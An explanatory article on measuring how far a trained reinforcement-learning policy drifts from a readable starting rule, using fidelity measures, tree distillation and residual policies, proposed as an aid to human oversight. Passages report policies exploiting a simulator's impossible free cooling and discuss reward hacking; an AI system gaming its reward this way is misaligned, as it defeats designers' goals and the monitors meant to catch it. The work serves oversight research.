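# Monitoring how far a trained policy has moved from the simple rule it started as

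## What is being tracked, and why it might help oversight

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller to raise later scores. Engineers have applied the method to games, robots, batteries and heating systems.

Some trained controllers begin as a rule that a person can read, such as "turn the heating on when the room is below 19 degrees". Others begin from random settings but can be compared with an existing readable rule for the same job. Training often produces a neural network, whose many numbers nobody can read as a rule. Monitoring drift means checking, at several points in training, how well the starting rule, or another equally short rule, still describes what the controller does. If the description gets worse, that might give early warning of trouble.

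### Policies, trees and imitation

*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) trains a heat pump controller in simulation, and its setup illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is the information the controller has at one moment, which here is the hour of the day, the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the lower limit of comfort. The *action* is one of five power levels for the pump. The controller receives a *reward* after each action, and the reward falls as discomfort and electricity cost rise. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the *return* is the total reward over an episode, sometimes with later rewards counted for less. A *policy* is a function that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

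The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes training as a repeated cycle of observing the state, applying an action, and observing the next state and the reward. The algorithm uses this record to change the policy, and engineers save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, during training.

A *decision tree* is a policy in a form that people can follow by hand. It starts with one test on the state ("is the room below 19 degrees?"), and each answer leads to another test or to an action. The thermostat rule is about the smallest possible tree, with one test and two actions. A neural network does not have this form, so researchers fit a *surrogate*, a readable model that imitates it. Trees are the most common choice. Saulières counted 34 works that fit surrogates to policies in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and 17 of them used trees.

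This fitting is called *distillation*. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) describe running the trained policy, recording the states it meets and the action it gives in each, and fitting a small model to those pairs. Later rounds can add states that the small model itself encounters. Van Puyvelde and colleagues distilled their heat-pump network into trees of 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests, and the trees' rewards approached the network's as the number of tests grew.

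*Fidelity* measures how closely the surrogate imitates the policy. The usual formula, given in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), is the fraction of states in which the two choose the same action. *ReShap* (2026) uses the word in the same sense. When actions are continuous, exact agreement is rare, and *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) used the mean squared error between the two actions instead. High fidelity means only that the surrogate copies the policy well, and the policy itself may still be bad.

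### Three readings of "still explained by its starting rule"

Suppose a thermostat policy starts out heating below 19 degrees and, after training, heats below 20.5. Whether the starting rule still explains the policy depends on how much of the rule we hold fixed.

If we hold all of this fixed, the measure is *rule agreement*, the share of states in which the policy acts as the unchanged starting rule would. The policy and the rule differ only between 19 and 20.5 degrees. If temperatures are spread evenly from 15 to 25 degrees, the two differ over 1.5 of those 10 degrees, so rule agreement is 85%.

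One can instead keep the rule's structure and refit its numbers to the policy. *Same-form fidelity* is the agreement between the refitted rule and the policy. In this example, the rule has the form "heat below some temperature". Setting that temperature to 20.5 reproduces the policy everywhere, so same-form fidelity is 100%.

*Same-size fidelity* also lets the surrogate's structure differ from the starting rule's. It is the policy's agreement with the best surrogate found that is no larger than the starting rule. For the thermostat, that surrogate can be any tree with a single test, on temperature or something else. Same-size fidelity is also 100% here, because the refitted thermostat is such a tree.

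Suppose training continues until the policy also responds to electricity prices and the time of day. From six in the evening until midnight, when electricity is expensive, the policy heats only below 17.5 degrees. From noon to six it heats below 22.5 to store warmth in the building. In the remaining twelve hours it heats below 20.5, as before. With the same even spread of temperatures at every hour, rule agreement drops to 80%. The best single threshold is still 20.5, but it now gives the wrong action for 20% of afternoon temperatures and 30% of evening ones, or 12.5% of all states. A single test on the price or the time of day does much worse, so same-form and same-size fidelity are both 87.5%. A tree with five tests would copy this policy exactly, so the policy is still readable, but its description is longer than the original rule.

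The two fidelity measures can also give different results. Suppose the policy ignores temperature and heats whenever electricity is cheap, which is three quarters of the time. A single test on the price describes this policy perfectly, but no temperature threshold describes it well.

| Policy after training | Rule agreement | Same-form fidelity | Same-size fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heats below 19 (unchanged) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
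| Heats below 20.5 | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Threshold varies with price and hour | 80% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Heats whenever electricity is cheap | 45% | 75% | 100% |

On a given set of states, the figures should never fall from left to right, because each column allows every surrogate the previous column allows, and more. If they do fall, the fitting procedure missed a better surrogate. The figures also depend on the choice of states. If the room's temperature is actually spread evenly between 18 and 22 degrees, the shift from 19 to 20.5 gives a rule agreement of 62.5% instead of 85%.

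"No larger" also has to be defined. Kohler and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability, so they use two proxies: the size of the written-out policy in bytes, and the time a computer takes to work out one action. These can give different results for trees, because tracing a single decision means following only one path. Whoever builds the surrogate must also decide whether it may use inputs that the starting rule never read. Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, compared cooling controllers for a simulated house in which the hand-written rule read 2 inputs, a trainable decision tree 4, and a neural network 26. A surrogate limited to the rule's two inputs could miss anything the network does with the other 24.

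Some shortfall in same-size fidelity is almost unavoidable. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) notes that in distillation generally, readable policies are usually less expressive than the trained policy, so a surrogate can imitate only part of it.

All three measures compare actions rather than the wording of rules, because similar rule lists are poor evidence that two policies act alike. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, extracted rules from eight independently trained policies, dividing up the states the same way for each. The rule sets overlapped substantially, with two sets sharing on average 56% of the rules found in either. Yet on fresh states the policies chose the same action 51.4% of the time, which Liu could not distinguish from chance.

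### The argument for watching the distance

The case for using drift in oversight runs as follows.

1. People have checked the starting rule.
2. The check carries over, at least roughly, to a policy that acts almost as the rule does.
3. A growing distance shows where, and from which point in training, the check no longer applies.
4. Reviewers have limited time, so they should spend it first where the distance has grown.

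People have checked such rules before, and it is reasonable to expect this when the rule is small. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) extracted a heating and cooling controller as a tree in which every test compares one input with one number, so that experts could read it and its designers could verify it. But every check covers a limited range of conditions. The rule in Graf and Emami's house cooled hard before the expensive afternoon hours and almost switched the cooling off during them. They tuned it on June weather, where it did well, but it did badly in cool months, probably because it ran the cooling when nobody needed it. A policy identical to that rule would show no drift in those months and would do just as badly.

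Whether the check carries over to a nearby policy depends on what "nearby" means, and it needs evidence. A lemma in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some support. If two policies' actions differ by at most ε in every state, then given the same starting conditions and some assumptions about the system, their expected outcomes differ by at most a constant times √ε. This bound tightens slowly, since making ε a hundred times smaller makes the bound only ten times smaller. More importantly, the lemma requires closeness in every state, while rule agreement is an average over states. A thermostat that copies the rule in 99% of states and shuts off in the coldest 1% has a rule agreement of 99%, even though those cold hours may be the ones that matter.

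The fidelity measures support a weaker conclusion. Someone who approved heating below 19 degrees has not approved heating below 20.5, even though same-form fidelity is 100%. But when the score is high, a reviewer can quickly check the policy again by reading the refitted rule, which is still one line long. This check becomes less trustworthy as same-size fidelity falls.

For rule agreement, distance shows almost by definition where the check lapses, because nobody has approved what the policy does in states where it differs from the rule. It remains an open question whether failures are more common in those states, or after the moments in training when the policy moves away from the rule, than elsewhere. If they are not, reviewers who follow the signal would find unreviewed behaviour but no more faults than by sampling at random. This premise most needs evidence, and the natural place to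 look for it is in studies of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its training reward while the outcome its designers want gets worse.

Banks ordinarily consider how much a model has changed when deciding when to review it. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued together in April 2026, banks generally validate a model before its first use. The timing of validation depends, among other things, on how often and how extensively the model changes, and use beyond the original application calls for further analysis. A drift measure would quantify "how extensively". This parallel makes it somewhat more plausible that measuring drift could help allocate scarce reviewers, but it is not evidence that changed models fail more often.

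### Much of the drift is wanted

The difficulty is that designers train a policy to improve on the rule, and a policy that never departed from the rule would have gained nothing from training.

In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) show how varied the results of training can be. They trained policies for four simulated cooling plants in a Brisbane office building and compared each with rules that an engineer might use. The policies did not start from those rules, which served only as a reference. In a plant with a chilled-water tank, the trained policy cut weekly cost by 7.8%, largely by filling the tank around midday when power was cheap. The best tuned rule cut it by 6.3%, and a second training run with a different random seed cut it by only 4.0%. When the task was to cool the building before the expensive hours,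 the policy saved 5.6% and a hand-tuned rule saved 12.0%. In a third plant, the policy arrived at essentially the rule that engineers already use.

Even a conspicuous departure can matter very little. At the remaining plant, the policy lowered the water temperature as the cooling load rose, while a standard rule based on outdoor air did not, yet their weekly energy use differed by only about 0.2%, less than the likely error of the simulation. Where a simulation contained a physically impossible source of free cooling, the policies quickly found and exploited it. Reporting each controller's undelivered cooling and highest supply temperature exposed these errors. A measure of distance from the rule would not have distinguished the exploit from the useful midday charging, because both were departures.

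A small surrogate can also leave out the part of a policy that makes it better. Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, trained a policy to run a building's battery using forecasts of price and demand. With the existing control set at zero, the policy scored 568 and a depth-five tree distilled from it scored 29, a loss of about 95% of the gain. Some of that loss may come from the tree's coarser actions, since it could only charge, discharge or idle, so the figure does not isolate the value of the lost logic. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, similarly found that high-fidelity surrogates of networks that predict numbers could still miss the networks' gains over simpler models.

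Some researchers treat a perfect match as a bad sign. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) calls a fidelity of 1.0 "actually undesirable" and prefers a model that departs from its decision tree on a small share of difficult cases. The models there matched their trees 89% of the time on average. If good training nearly always produces some drift, an alarm triggered by any drift will go off in nearly every good run, so a useful monitor has to consider how large the drift is, where it occurs or when it happens.

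Tracking when a policy moves away from its starting rule, at least, looks promising. Graf and Emami wrote their cooling rule into a trainable tree, then trained it. The trees generally stayed near the rule and roughly matched its cost in June. In some runs, especially those with large training steps or settings that encouraged exploration, the policy immediately jumped away from the rule and ended up no better than a tree initialized at random. They do not count how often this happened. A single measurement at the end of training would have shown how far the policy had moved in those runs, but not that it had moved immediately.

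## Choosing the starting rule and checking that the policy begins there

Graf and Emami could tell that some of their cooling policies had jumped away from the rule because they knew where the policies had started. Many policies start only near their rule, and some are never close to it. The first measurement should therefore be the policy's agreement with the rule at step zero, after any copying or initialisation but before reinforcement learning changes the policy. The expected level of agreement depends on how the policy acquired the rule.

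| Relation between policy and rule | Distance at step zero | What a later increase means |
|---|---|---|
| A person's rules set the network's weights | Small, but often above zero | Training has moved a threshold, an input weight or an action |
| A network copies a controller | The copying error | Training has added disagreement beyond the copying error |
| The policy is the rule plus a learned correction | Zero, if the correction starts at zero | The correction has grown |
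| A program and a network train in turns | Zero for the program, small for the network | The program has changed, or the network has outgrown it |
| The policy never received the rule | About what chance would give | The policy is leaving a rule it had approached |

### Rules written into the weights

Silva and Gombolay (2021), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, turned a person's decision tree directly into a small network. Each test in the tree becomes a unit that computes

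D = σ(α(w·x − c))

x is the state as a list of numbers, w picks out the input being tested, c is the threshold, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. D is the degree to which the test is true. A high α makes the test nearly yes-or-no, and an α of zero makes D equal 0.5 for every state. Each leaf of the tree holds weights on the actions, and the network adds up these weights after multiplying each leaf's weights by the probability of reaching that leaf.

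Their example comes from cart pole, a task in which a moving cart must balance a pole. The rule is to push left if the cart is right of centre and otherwise to push right. With the cart 2 units right of centre and α at its initial value of 1, D is 0.88, so the network pushes left 88% of the time where the rule always would. (With the final normalising step that their general description includes but the example omits, the figure would be 68%.) At 0.1 units right of centre, D is 0.52, so the network pushes left only 52% of the time. A network whose weights encode the rule exactly can therefore agree with it well below 100% of the time.

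Counting only the most probable action removes the gap for this tree, but not for every tree. Suppose a rule pushes left only when two tests are true, and in some state each test has a D of 0.6. The rule pushes left in that state, but the network does so with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

Training also adjusts α. If α alone rose from 1 to 3, agreement in the first example would rise from 88% to 99.8% without any change in the threshold. Silva and Gombolay tracked change by comparing each checkpoint's parameters with the initial ones, and found that the parameters moved throughout training. That distance is easy to compute but can mislead, because doubling w and c while halving α changes the parameters without changing any action. Their method can also replace a leaf with a new test and two new leaves, which makes the policy a larger tree than the starting rule.

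Most of the movement in their experiments was useful. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the untrained network won 10.7% to 14.1% of games against built-in opponents at four difficulty levels. After training, it won every game at the two easiest levels, 82.2% at medium and 26% at hard. None of the other methods they tried won a game, including two that had access to the same rules. However, they undid any update that lowered the chance of winning, which many training runs would not do.

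### Networks that copy a controller

It is often simpler to train an ordinary network to imitate the rule. The copy is never perfect, so drift is measured from its initial level of disagreement with the rule. If the copy matches the rule in 96% of states at step zero and in 90% later, agreement has fallen by 6 points, not 10.

Even the 6 points are a net figure. Training might have repaired 3 points of copying error and added 9 points of new disagreement. In that case, the later checkpoint would agree with the step-zero copy in only 88% of states, so comparing it with that copy as well as with the rule would reveal the larger change.

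The baseline also depends on which states are used to measure it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a copy with low imitation error can still fail once it is in control if the demonstrations did not cover the states it then meets. It therefore makes sense to measure the baseline on states the copy visits as well as those the controller visits.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) shows that a network can lose behaviour it copied from a rule. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a rule for a grid-world task in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door, puts the key down and picks up a box in the next room. The researchers replaced one or two of the rule's eight sub-skills with random actions and pretrained a network on the damaged rule's successful episodes. Returns mostly started high, then sank to near zero between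 500,000 and a million training steps. With one damaged sub-skill, returns recovered to roughly 0.4 to 0.7 by two million steps.

Kadkol and Wong attribute the collapse to training that overwrote the copied behaviour before the network had learned to make up for the damaged skill. They report returns but not agreement with the rule, so we can only guess that agreement fell at the same time. If it did, drift would have accompanied a real failure, but the failure was already clear from the return. Agreement might also have stayed low while the policy recovered.

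In their setup, the rule used the full state of the grid, but the network received only part of it. This matters for a baseline because when two situations look identical to the network but call for different actions under the rule, the network must act differently from the rule in at least one of them, however well it copies.

Early in training, a quarter of the agent's actions came straight from the rule and another quarter were random. Both shares then shrank to 2.5%. Suppose the network's choice matches the rule in 80% of states throughout, and a random action matches in 20%. Agreement with the rule, computed from the training log, would rise from 70% to 79% even though the network had not changed. The monitor should therefore query the network directly, with exploration switched off.

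The training method affects how far a policy moves from its starting point. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, trained a policy to decide which of 51 power stations to run over 72 hours, starting from a policy that copied an exact solver's schedules. Standard fine-tuning moved the policy back towards running too many stations, as policies trained from scratch do. Conservative fine-tuning did not, and it brought the cost to within 2.6% of the optimum. The solver is not a rule anyone could read, but it can serve as a baseline in the same way as a simple rule.

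### A rule plus a correction

A policy can also keep the rule and learn only what to add to it. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, write this as

π_θ(s) = π(s) + f_θ(s)

where π is the fixed rule and f_θ is a network's correction in state s. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) proposed the same form at about the same time. The rule can be very short. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks* (2019) it moves a robot arm towards its target in proportion to the remaining distance, with factors of 1, 1 and 0.3 along the three axes. For an arm 5 cm above the target, the rule's command is 1.5 units downwards. If the correction adds 0.2, the policy has moved 0.2 from the rule in that state.

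Silver and colleagues set the network's last layer to zero, so the correction is zero everywhere and the policy starts out identical to the rule. From then on, the average size of the correction measures the drift directly, without fitting a surrogate or subtracting its copying error. This average should be compared with the size of the rule's own command, because a correction of −π(s) cancels the rule completely even though the rule is still in the code. Silver and colleagues similarly distinguish between a nearly perfect rule, which the network corrects, and a poor one, which provides only "hints" for exploration.

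A policy may move away from its starting rule early, and get worse, because the critic, a second network that estimates how good each action is, starts untrained and pushes the policy in poor directions. One remedy is to train the critic alone for a while. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) describes holding the learned correction at zero for the first million steps for this purpose. *Residual MPC* (2025) adds a learned correction to a walking robot's controller, which plans ahead with a model. That correction is just as measurable, but the controller it modifies is not a short rule.

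A related design takes a weighted average of the two controllers. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, use

mixed action = (learned action + λ × rule's action) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 0 the rule has no influence, at 1 the two count equally, and at 4 the rule supplies 80% of the action. Subtracting the rule's action from both sides gives

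mixed action − rule's action = (learned action − rule's action) / (1 + λ)

so the mixture is always 1 + λ times closer to the rule than the learned part is. It does not start at the rule unless the learned part does.

A larger weight λ on the rule makes the policy more reliable but limits how far it can move from the rule. The weight reduces the variance that training introduces into the policy by a factor of (1 + λ)², which is 25 when λ is 4. But even if the learned part converges to the best action, the mixture keeps λ/(1 + λ) of the rule's own error, or 80% when λ is 4. In the reported tests, values around 4 for cart pole and 5 for a car-following task worked best. Pretraining on the rule and then training without it gave worse and more variable results on cart pole.

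Anyone monitoring such a policy needs to record λ alongside the distance. If the learned action is 10 units from the rule's, lowering λ from 4 to 1 moves the mixture from 2 to 5 units away, even if the learned action stays the same. One version of the method automatically lowers λ wherever the critic's predictions become more accurate.

### Programs and networks in turn

A network can also move to a policy that no short program reproduces. Researchers call this the representation gap, which *InnateCoder* (2025) describes as the case where the available programs do not include the policy they are supposed to imitate. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that tree programs could not match some networks, even with many nodes. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) avoids the problem by training the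 program directly on reward instead of having it imitate a network.

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep the network close to what a program can express. Their method, PROPEL, starts from a program π and repeats two steps:

1. Hold π fixed and train a network f so that the combined policy π + λf performs better.
2. Fit a new program to imitate the combined policy, and use it as π in the next round.

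Here λ multiplies the learned part, so a larger value allows more movement, the reverse of its role in Cheng and colleagues' formula.

PROPEL calls for measuring two distances. The first, between the combined policy and the program fitted to it, shows whether a program can still describe the policy. The second, between the current program and the original one, shows how far that description has moved. A monitor that tracked only the first could report a good fit in every round while the policy ended up far from the rule people had checked.

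In a car-racing simulator, Verma and colleagues began with a hand-written controller that took 313 seconds to lap one track and never crashed. The final programs, which had moved away from this rule, had a median time of 94 seconds, but 4% of the runs crashed. On the hardest track, the time fell from 403 to 257 seconds, and 16% of runs crashed.

A driving policy may be safe for reasons other than staying close to a program. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier programs had coped better with unfamiliar tracks because they drove slowly. They trained ordinary neural networks with a reward that made speeding less attractive. Only 17 of 45 learned to finish their training track, but between 69% and 100% of those also finished each new track.

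### Rules the policy was never given

Industry has many rules that can serve purely as a reference, as they did for Zhao and colleagues' cooling plants. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID, a textbook form that reacts to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. In finance, the Black-Scholes formula can serve as the reference for a learned hedge.

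Agreement with the rule at step zero means little, because an untrained network may choose the same action everywhere, and its agreement is then just how often the rule chooses that action. Agreement may rise during training before it falls, since networks tend to learn simple functions first. Drift is therefore better measured from a later checkpoint, either one chosen in advance or the one where agreement peaks.

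A policy can learn from a rule without initially following it. Kadkol and Wong also used their damaged rules only to teach the network which states were promising, giving every action in a state the same initial value so that the network began with no preference for the rule's actions. Its returns never collapsed, and when only one skill was damaged, they usually reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps.

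Measuring a policy's distance from a rule of this kind can expose a flaw learned in training. The policies that Pramita and O'Sullivan trained from scratch ran about twice as many power stations as the optimum, at 39–64% higher cost. A simple rule that ranks stations by cost came within 1.6–7% of the optimal cost, or 10–24% once unmet demand carried a price. The researchers traced the extra stations to exploration, which switched stations off at random during training, so running spare ones protected against shortages. The policies beat the rule under comparable random switching, but the spare stations made them more expensive without it.

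### What makes a rule worth measuring from

A useful reference is a rule that people have checked, that performs acceptably, and that covers the states the policy will encounter. Coverage is easy to overlook. Silver and colleagues had a rule that pushed a block to its target almost perfectly, but its success rate fell to about 45% when they made the block slippery. Training raised the success rate to nearly 100%. Agreement with the original rule would have been a poor way to judge the trained policy, because the rule was designed for a less slippery block.

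A policy's agreement with a poor rule may reveal little about how often the policy is wrong. Suppose each state has one right action. If the rule chooses it in 98% of states and the policy agrees with the rule in only 60%, the policy must be wrong in at least 38%, because at most 2 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement can be corrections. If the rule is right in only 60% of states, the same agreement is compatible with a perfect policy or, when there are two actions, with one that is right in just 20%. In general, the policy's error rate is at least the rule's accuracy minus the agreement rate, so this bound is uninformative when the rule's accuracy is no higher than the agreement rate.

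Rules written by language models need particular care because people can read them but may not have done so yet. In Kadkol and Wong's study, such rules sometimes made the agent walk in circles or alternate between two actions. The researchers watched each rule run and asked for corrections, about six times for the longest task. *CAMEL* (2025) describes a similar check for simulated robots. A language model writes several candidate controllers in Python, and experts choose among them from videos because the return from a trial run can be misleading.

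*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a control program instead of a neural network. A coding agent writes the program, tests it and revises the code, so a reviewer can see what changed by comparing two versions line by line.

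## Distilling each checkpoint into a tree, a formula or a short program

Unlike rule agreement, same-form and same-size fidelity require fitting a new surrogate to every checkpoint. A badly fitted surrogate lowers these scores just as real drift does, so someone monitoring drift has to fit surrogates more carefully than someone who distils a policy once.

Refitting the starting rule's numbers is usually easier than computing same-size fidelity, which requires searching over structures as well as numbers. For the thermostat, one can refit by trying every threshold from 15 to 25 degrees in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one that matches the policy most often.

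### Collecting the states

Most methods follow some version of this procedure.

1. Run the checkpoint with exploration switched off and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the checkpoint takes there.
3. Fit a surrogate to these pairs.
4. Let the surrogate control the system and record the states it reaches.
5. Label those states with the actions the checkpoint would have taken, and add them to the earlier pairs.
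6. Refit the surrogate to the whole collection, and repeat from step 4 for a set number of rounds.

Plain copying, or behavioural cloning, stops after step 3. The full loop is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tried on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. In the general form, which *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes out, the states in round t come from a mixture of two policies:

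π_t = β_t π* + (1 − β_t) π̂_t

Here π* is the original policy, π̂_t is the current surrogate, and β_t is the original policy's share of control. The six steps above set β_t to 1 in the first round and to 0 afterwards.

A plain copy, like the networks that copy a controller, can fail in states that its examples do not cover. Suppose a copied thermostat switches the heating off slightly too early and the room cools to 14 degrees. The trained policy never let the room get that cold, so the data contain no examples at that temperature, and the copy may make a worse mistake next.

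*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) restates an older bound on the damage a copy's errors can do. If the copy errs in a fraction ε of the states the original visits, an episode lasts T steps, and each step costs at most 1, then the copy's expected cost can exceed the original's by up to T²ε. One factor of T counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound is 10 out of a possible 100. With 1,000 steps, it is 1,000 out of a possible 1,000, so every step could go wrong.

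Kohler and colleagues compared plain copying with DAgger by fitting about 40,000 surrogates (trees, linear rules and small networks) to existing trained policies. The surrogates fitted with DAgger collected more reward than the plain copies on classic control tasks and simulated robots.

DAgger has a drawback for monitoring. Li and colleagues point out that it adds states the original policy might never encounter, and that these states still affect the tree's structure. A tree limited to five tests might use two of them on situations that arise only when the tree is in control, and so match the policy less well on the policy's own states than a plain copy could. Steps 1 to 3 are enough if the surrogate serves only to measure agreement on the policy's own states, but it needs the full loop if people will also run it or read it as a stand-in for the policy.

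### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

The procedure so far treats all mismatches alike. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would be expensive. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, states the weight as

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

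Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the original policy from then on. V(s) is the expected return if the original policy also chooses the first action. On a freezing night, the return might be −2 with heating and −12 without it. If the policy heats, the weight is 10. On a mild afternoon, the two returns might be −2 and −2.1, for a weight of 0.1. VIPER resamples the collected states in proportion to their weights and fits an ordinary tree to the new sample, so the freezing night counts a hundred times as much as the mild afternoon.

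When a training method produces action probabilities but no Q, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability as Q. With the matching definition of V, which Li and colleagues give, V is zero and the weight is minus the logarithm of the least likely action's probability. A state in which the policy is split 60/40 between two actions has a weight of 0.92, and a state with a 99/1 split has a weight of 4.6. These weights reflect how strongly the policy favors some actions over others, which may have little to do with how bad a mistake would be. Policies often come to favor some actions more strongly during training, so the fitted tree could change between two checkpoints that have the same most likely action in every state.

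VIPER also gives a state the same weight whichever wrong action the tree chooses. Suppose a heat pump has five power levels and the policy chooses the fourth. The third level would be almost as good, while switching off would be very costly, yet both count as the same error. Li and colleagues instead charge the tree for the action it actually chooses, using the *advantage*

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

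which is how much better or worse action a is than what the policy would do. They found that this objective alone works only when the tree is large. For smaller trees they add a fixed penalty for every mismatch.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* combines the same two ingredients for linear surrogates. Its method, EXPLAIN, looks for the surrogate that maximises

J − ηL

where J is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions, L is the squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and η sets the balance. It works from one fixed batch of recorded episodes and never queries the policy again, which helps when only logs survive. On a balancing task with 100 possible actions, many of them equivalent, the advantage term gave higher and steadier returns than copying alone. When a car had to climb out of a valley, where small errors matter less, copying alone was enough.

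The same method reduced a trading policy to a short rule. The policy read many figures from an order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The surrogate essentially buys when the quantity bid at the best price exceeds the quantity offered, and sells short when it is smaller. This rule makes a profit if trades cost nothing. An analysis of which inputs mattered to the original model had rated most of them as important, so it did not reveal this simple rule.

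Weighting can lower plain fidelity. Suppose a one-test tree can match the policy in either the coldest 10% of states or a mild 30%, but not both, and matches it everywhere else. Without weights, the best tree matches the mild states and agrees with the policy 90% of the time. With the weights of 10 and 0.1 from above, the best tree matches the cold states and agrees 70% of the time. The weighted tree may well be more useful to read, but a monitor that switched from the unweighted tree to the weighted one would report a 20-point drop in fidelity for a policy that had not changed.

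### Growing and pruning a tree

Most of this work grows trees with CART, an algorithm from 1984. CART starts with all the states in one group. It tries each input and each threshold, picks the test that best separates the actions, and repeats the process on the two groups that result. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

1 − Σ p_k²

where p_k is the share of the group's states in which the policy takes action k.

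Suppose the policy heats in 80 of 100 states. The impurity is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. A test then splits the states into 50 in which the policy always heats and 50 of which it heats in 30. The two groups have impurities of 0 and 0.48, so the split lowers the average impurity to 0.24. Counting errors would miss this improvement, because predicting "heat" in both groups is wrong in 20 states, the same number as before the split. Li and colleagues show that cost-weighted trees have the same problem and use a related measure, entropy, to avoid it.

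CART never revises an early test, so it can miss a better tree of the same size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those from plain DAgger but still do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance. Same-size fidelity is therefore a lower limit on how well a rule of that size could describe the policy. An easy safeguard is to score the refitted starting rule as well and keep whichever surrogate matches the policy better, so that same-size fidelity is never below same-form fidelity.

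Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten trained networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned the trees to make them smaller. Their simplest operation merges two neighbouring leaves that give the same action, without changing the tree's behaviour. A second caps the depth, and a third removes tests within groups of states that nearly all have the same action.

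Their most elaborate method counts how often the tree visits each node as it runs. It removes a batch of the least visited nodes, runs the tree again, and accepts the cut if the return stays above a floor. Otherwise, it halves the batch and tries again, because some rarely visited nodes are essential. This method did better than the simpler ones on most tasks.

Before pruning, the difference in return between tree and network already varied widely between tasks. For a simulated swimmer, both had a return of 355. For the running robot HalfCheetah, the tree got 5,023 and the network 8,898, and for the walking robot Walker2d, the tree got 1,815 and the network 3,917. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves probably explains these losses. In one version of a moon-landing task, the tree did better than its network, with 233 against 149. Ringer and Tokic report returns but not fidelity,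 so a tree that scored as well as its network may still have acted differently.

Return does not fall smoothly as a tree shrinks. In another version of the landing task, a tree of 1,024 leaves scored 237, a tree of 116 leaves scored 138, and a tree of 32 leaves scored 206. These scores varied a great deal between episodes, so part of the pattern may be chance. For monitoring, pruning should be limited by a minimum level of agreement with the policy rather than a minimum return, because a pruned tree can score as well as the policy while behaving differently.

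### Features, and a tree that a computer can check

A tree can only test the inputs it receives, and the choice of inputs can matter more than the fitting algorithm. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained networks to control simulated drones that search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets while exchanging short messages. With five drones and the 14 raw numbers each network observes, trees of depth 15 matched the networks 78.2% of the time. Adding hand-made spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 89.4%. Adding features describing the messages raised it to 94.7%, and adding features describing progress on the task raised it to 97.9%.

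Each of these trees has about 1,800 tests, too many for a person to read in full. Farooq and Iqbal wanted trees that software could check, and they suggest that human auditors look only at branches of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. The 97.9% figure therefore doesn't show what fidelity to expect from a tree as small as a short starting rule. Even trees of depth 10, which can hold about a thousand tests, reached only 91.2%.

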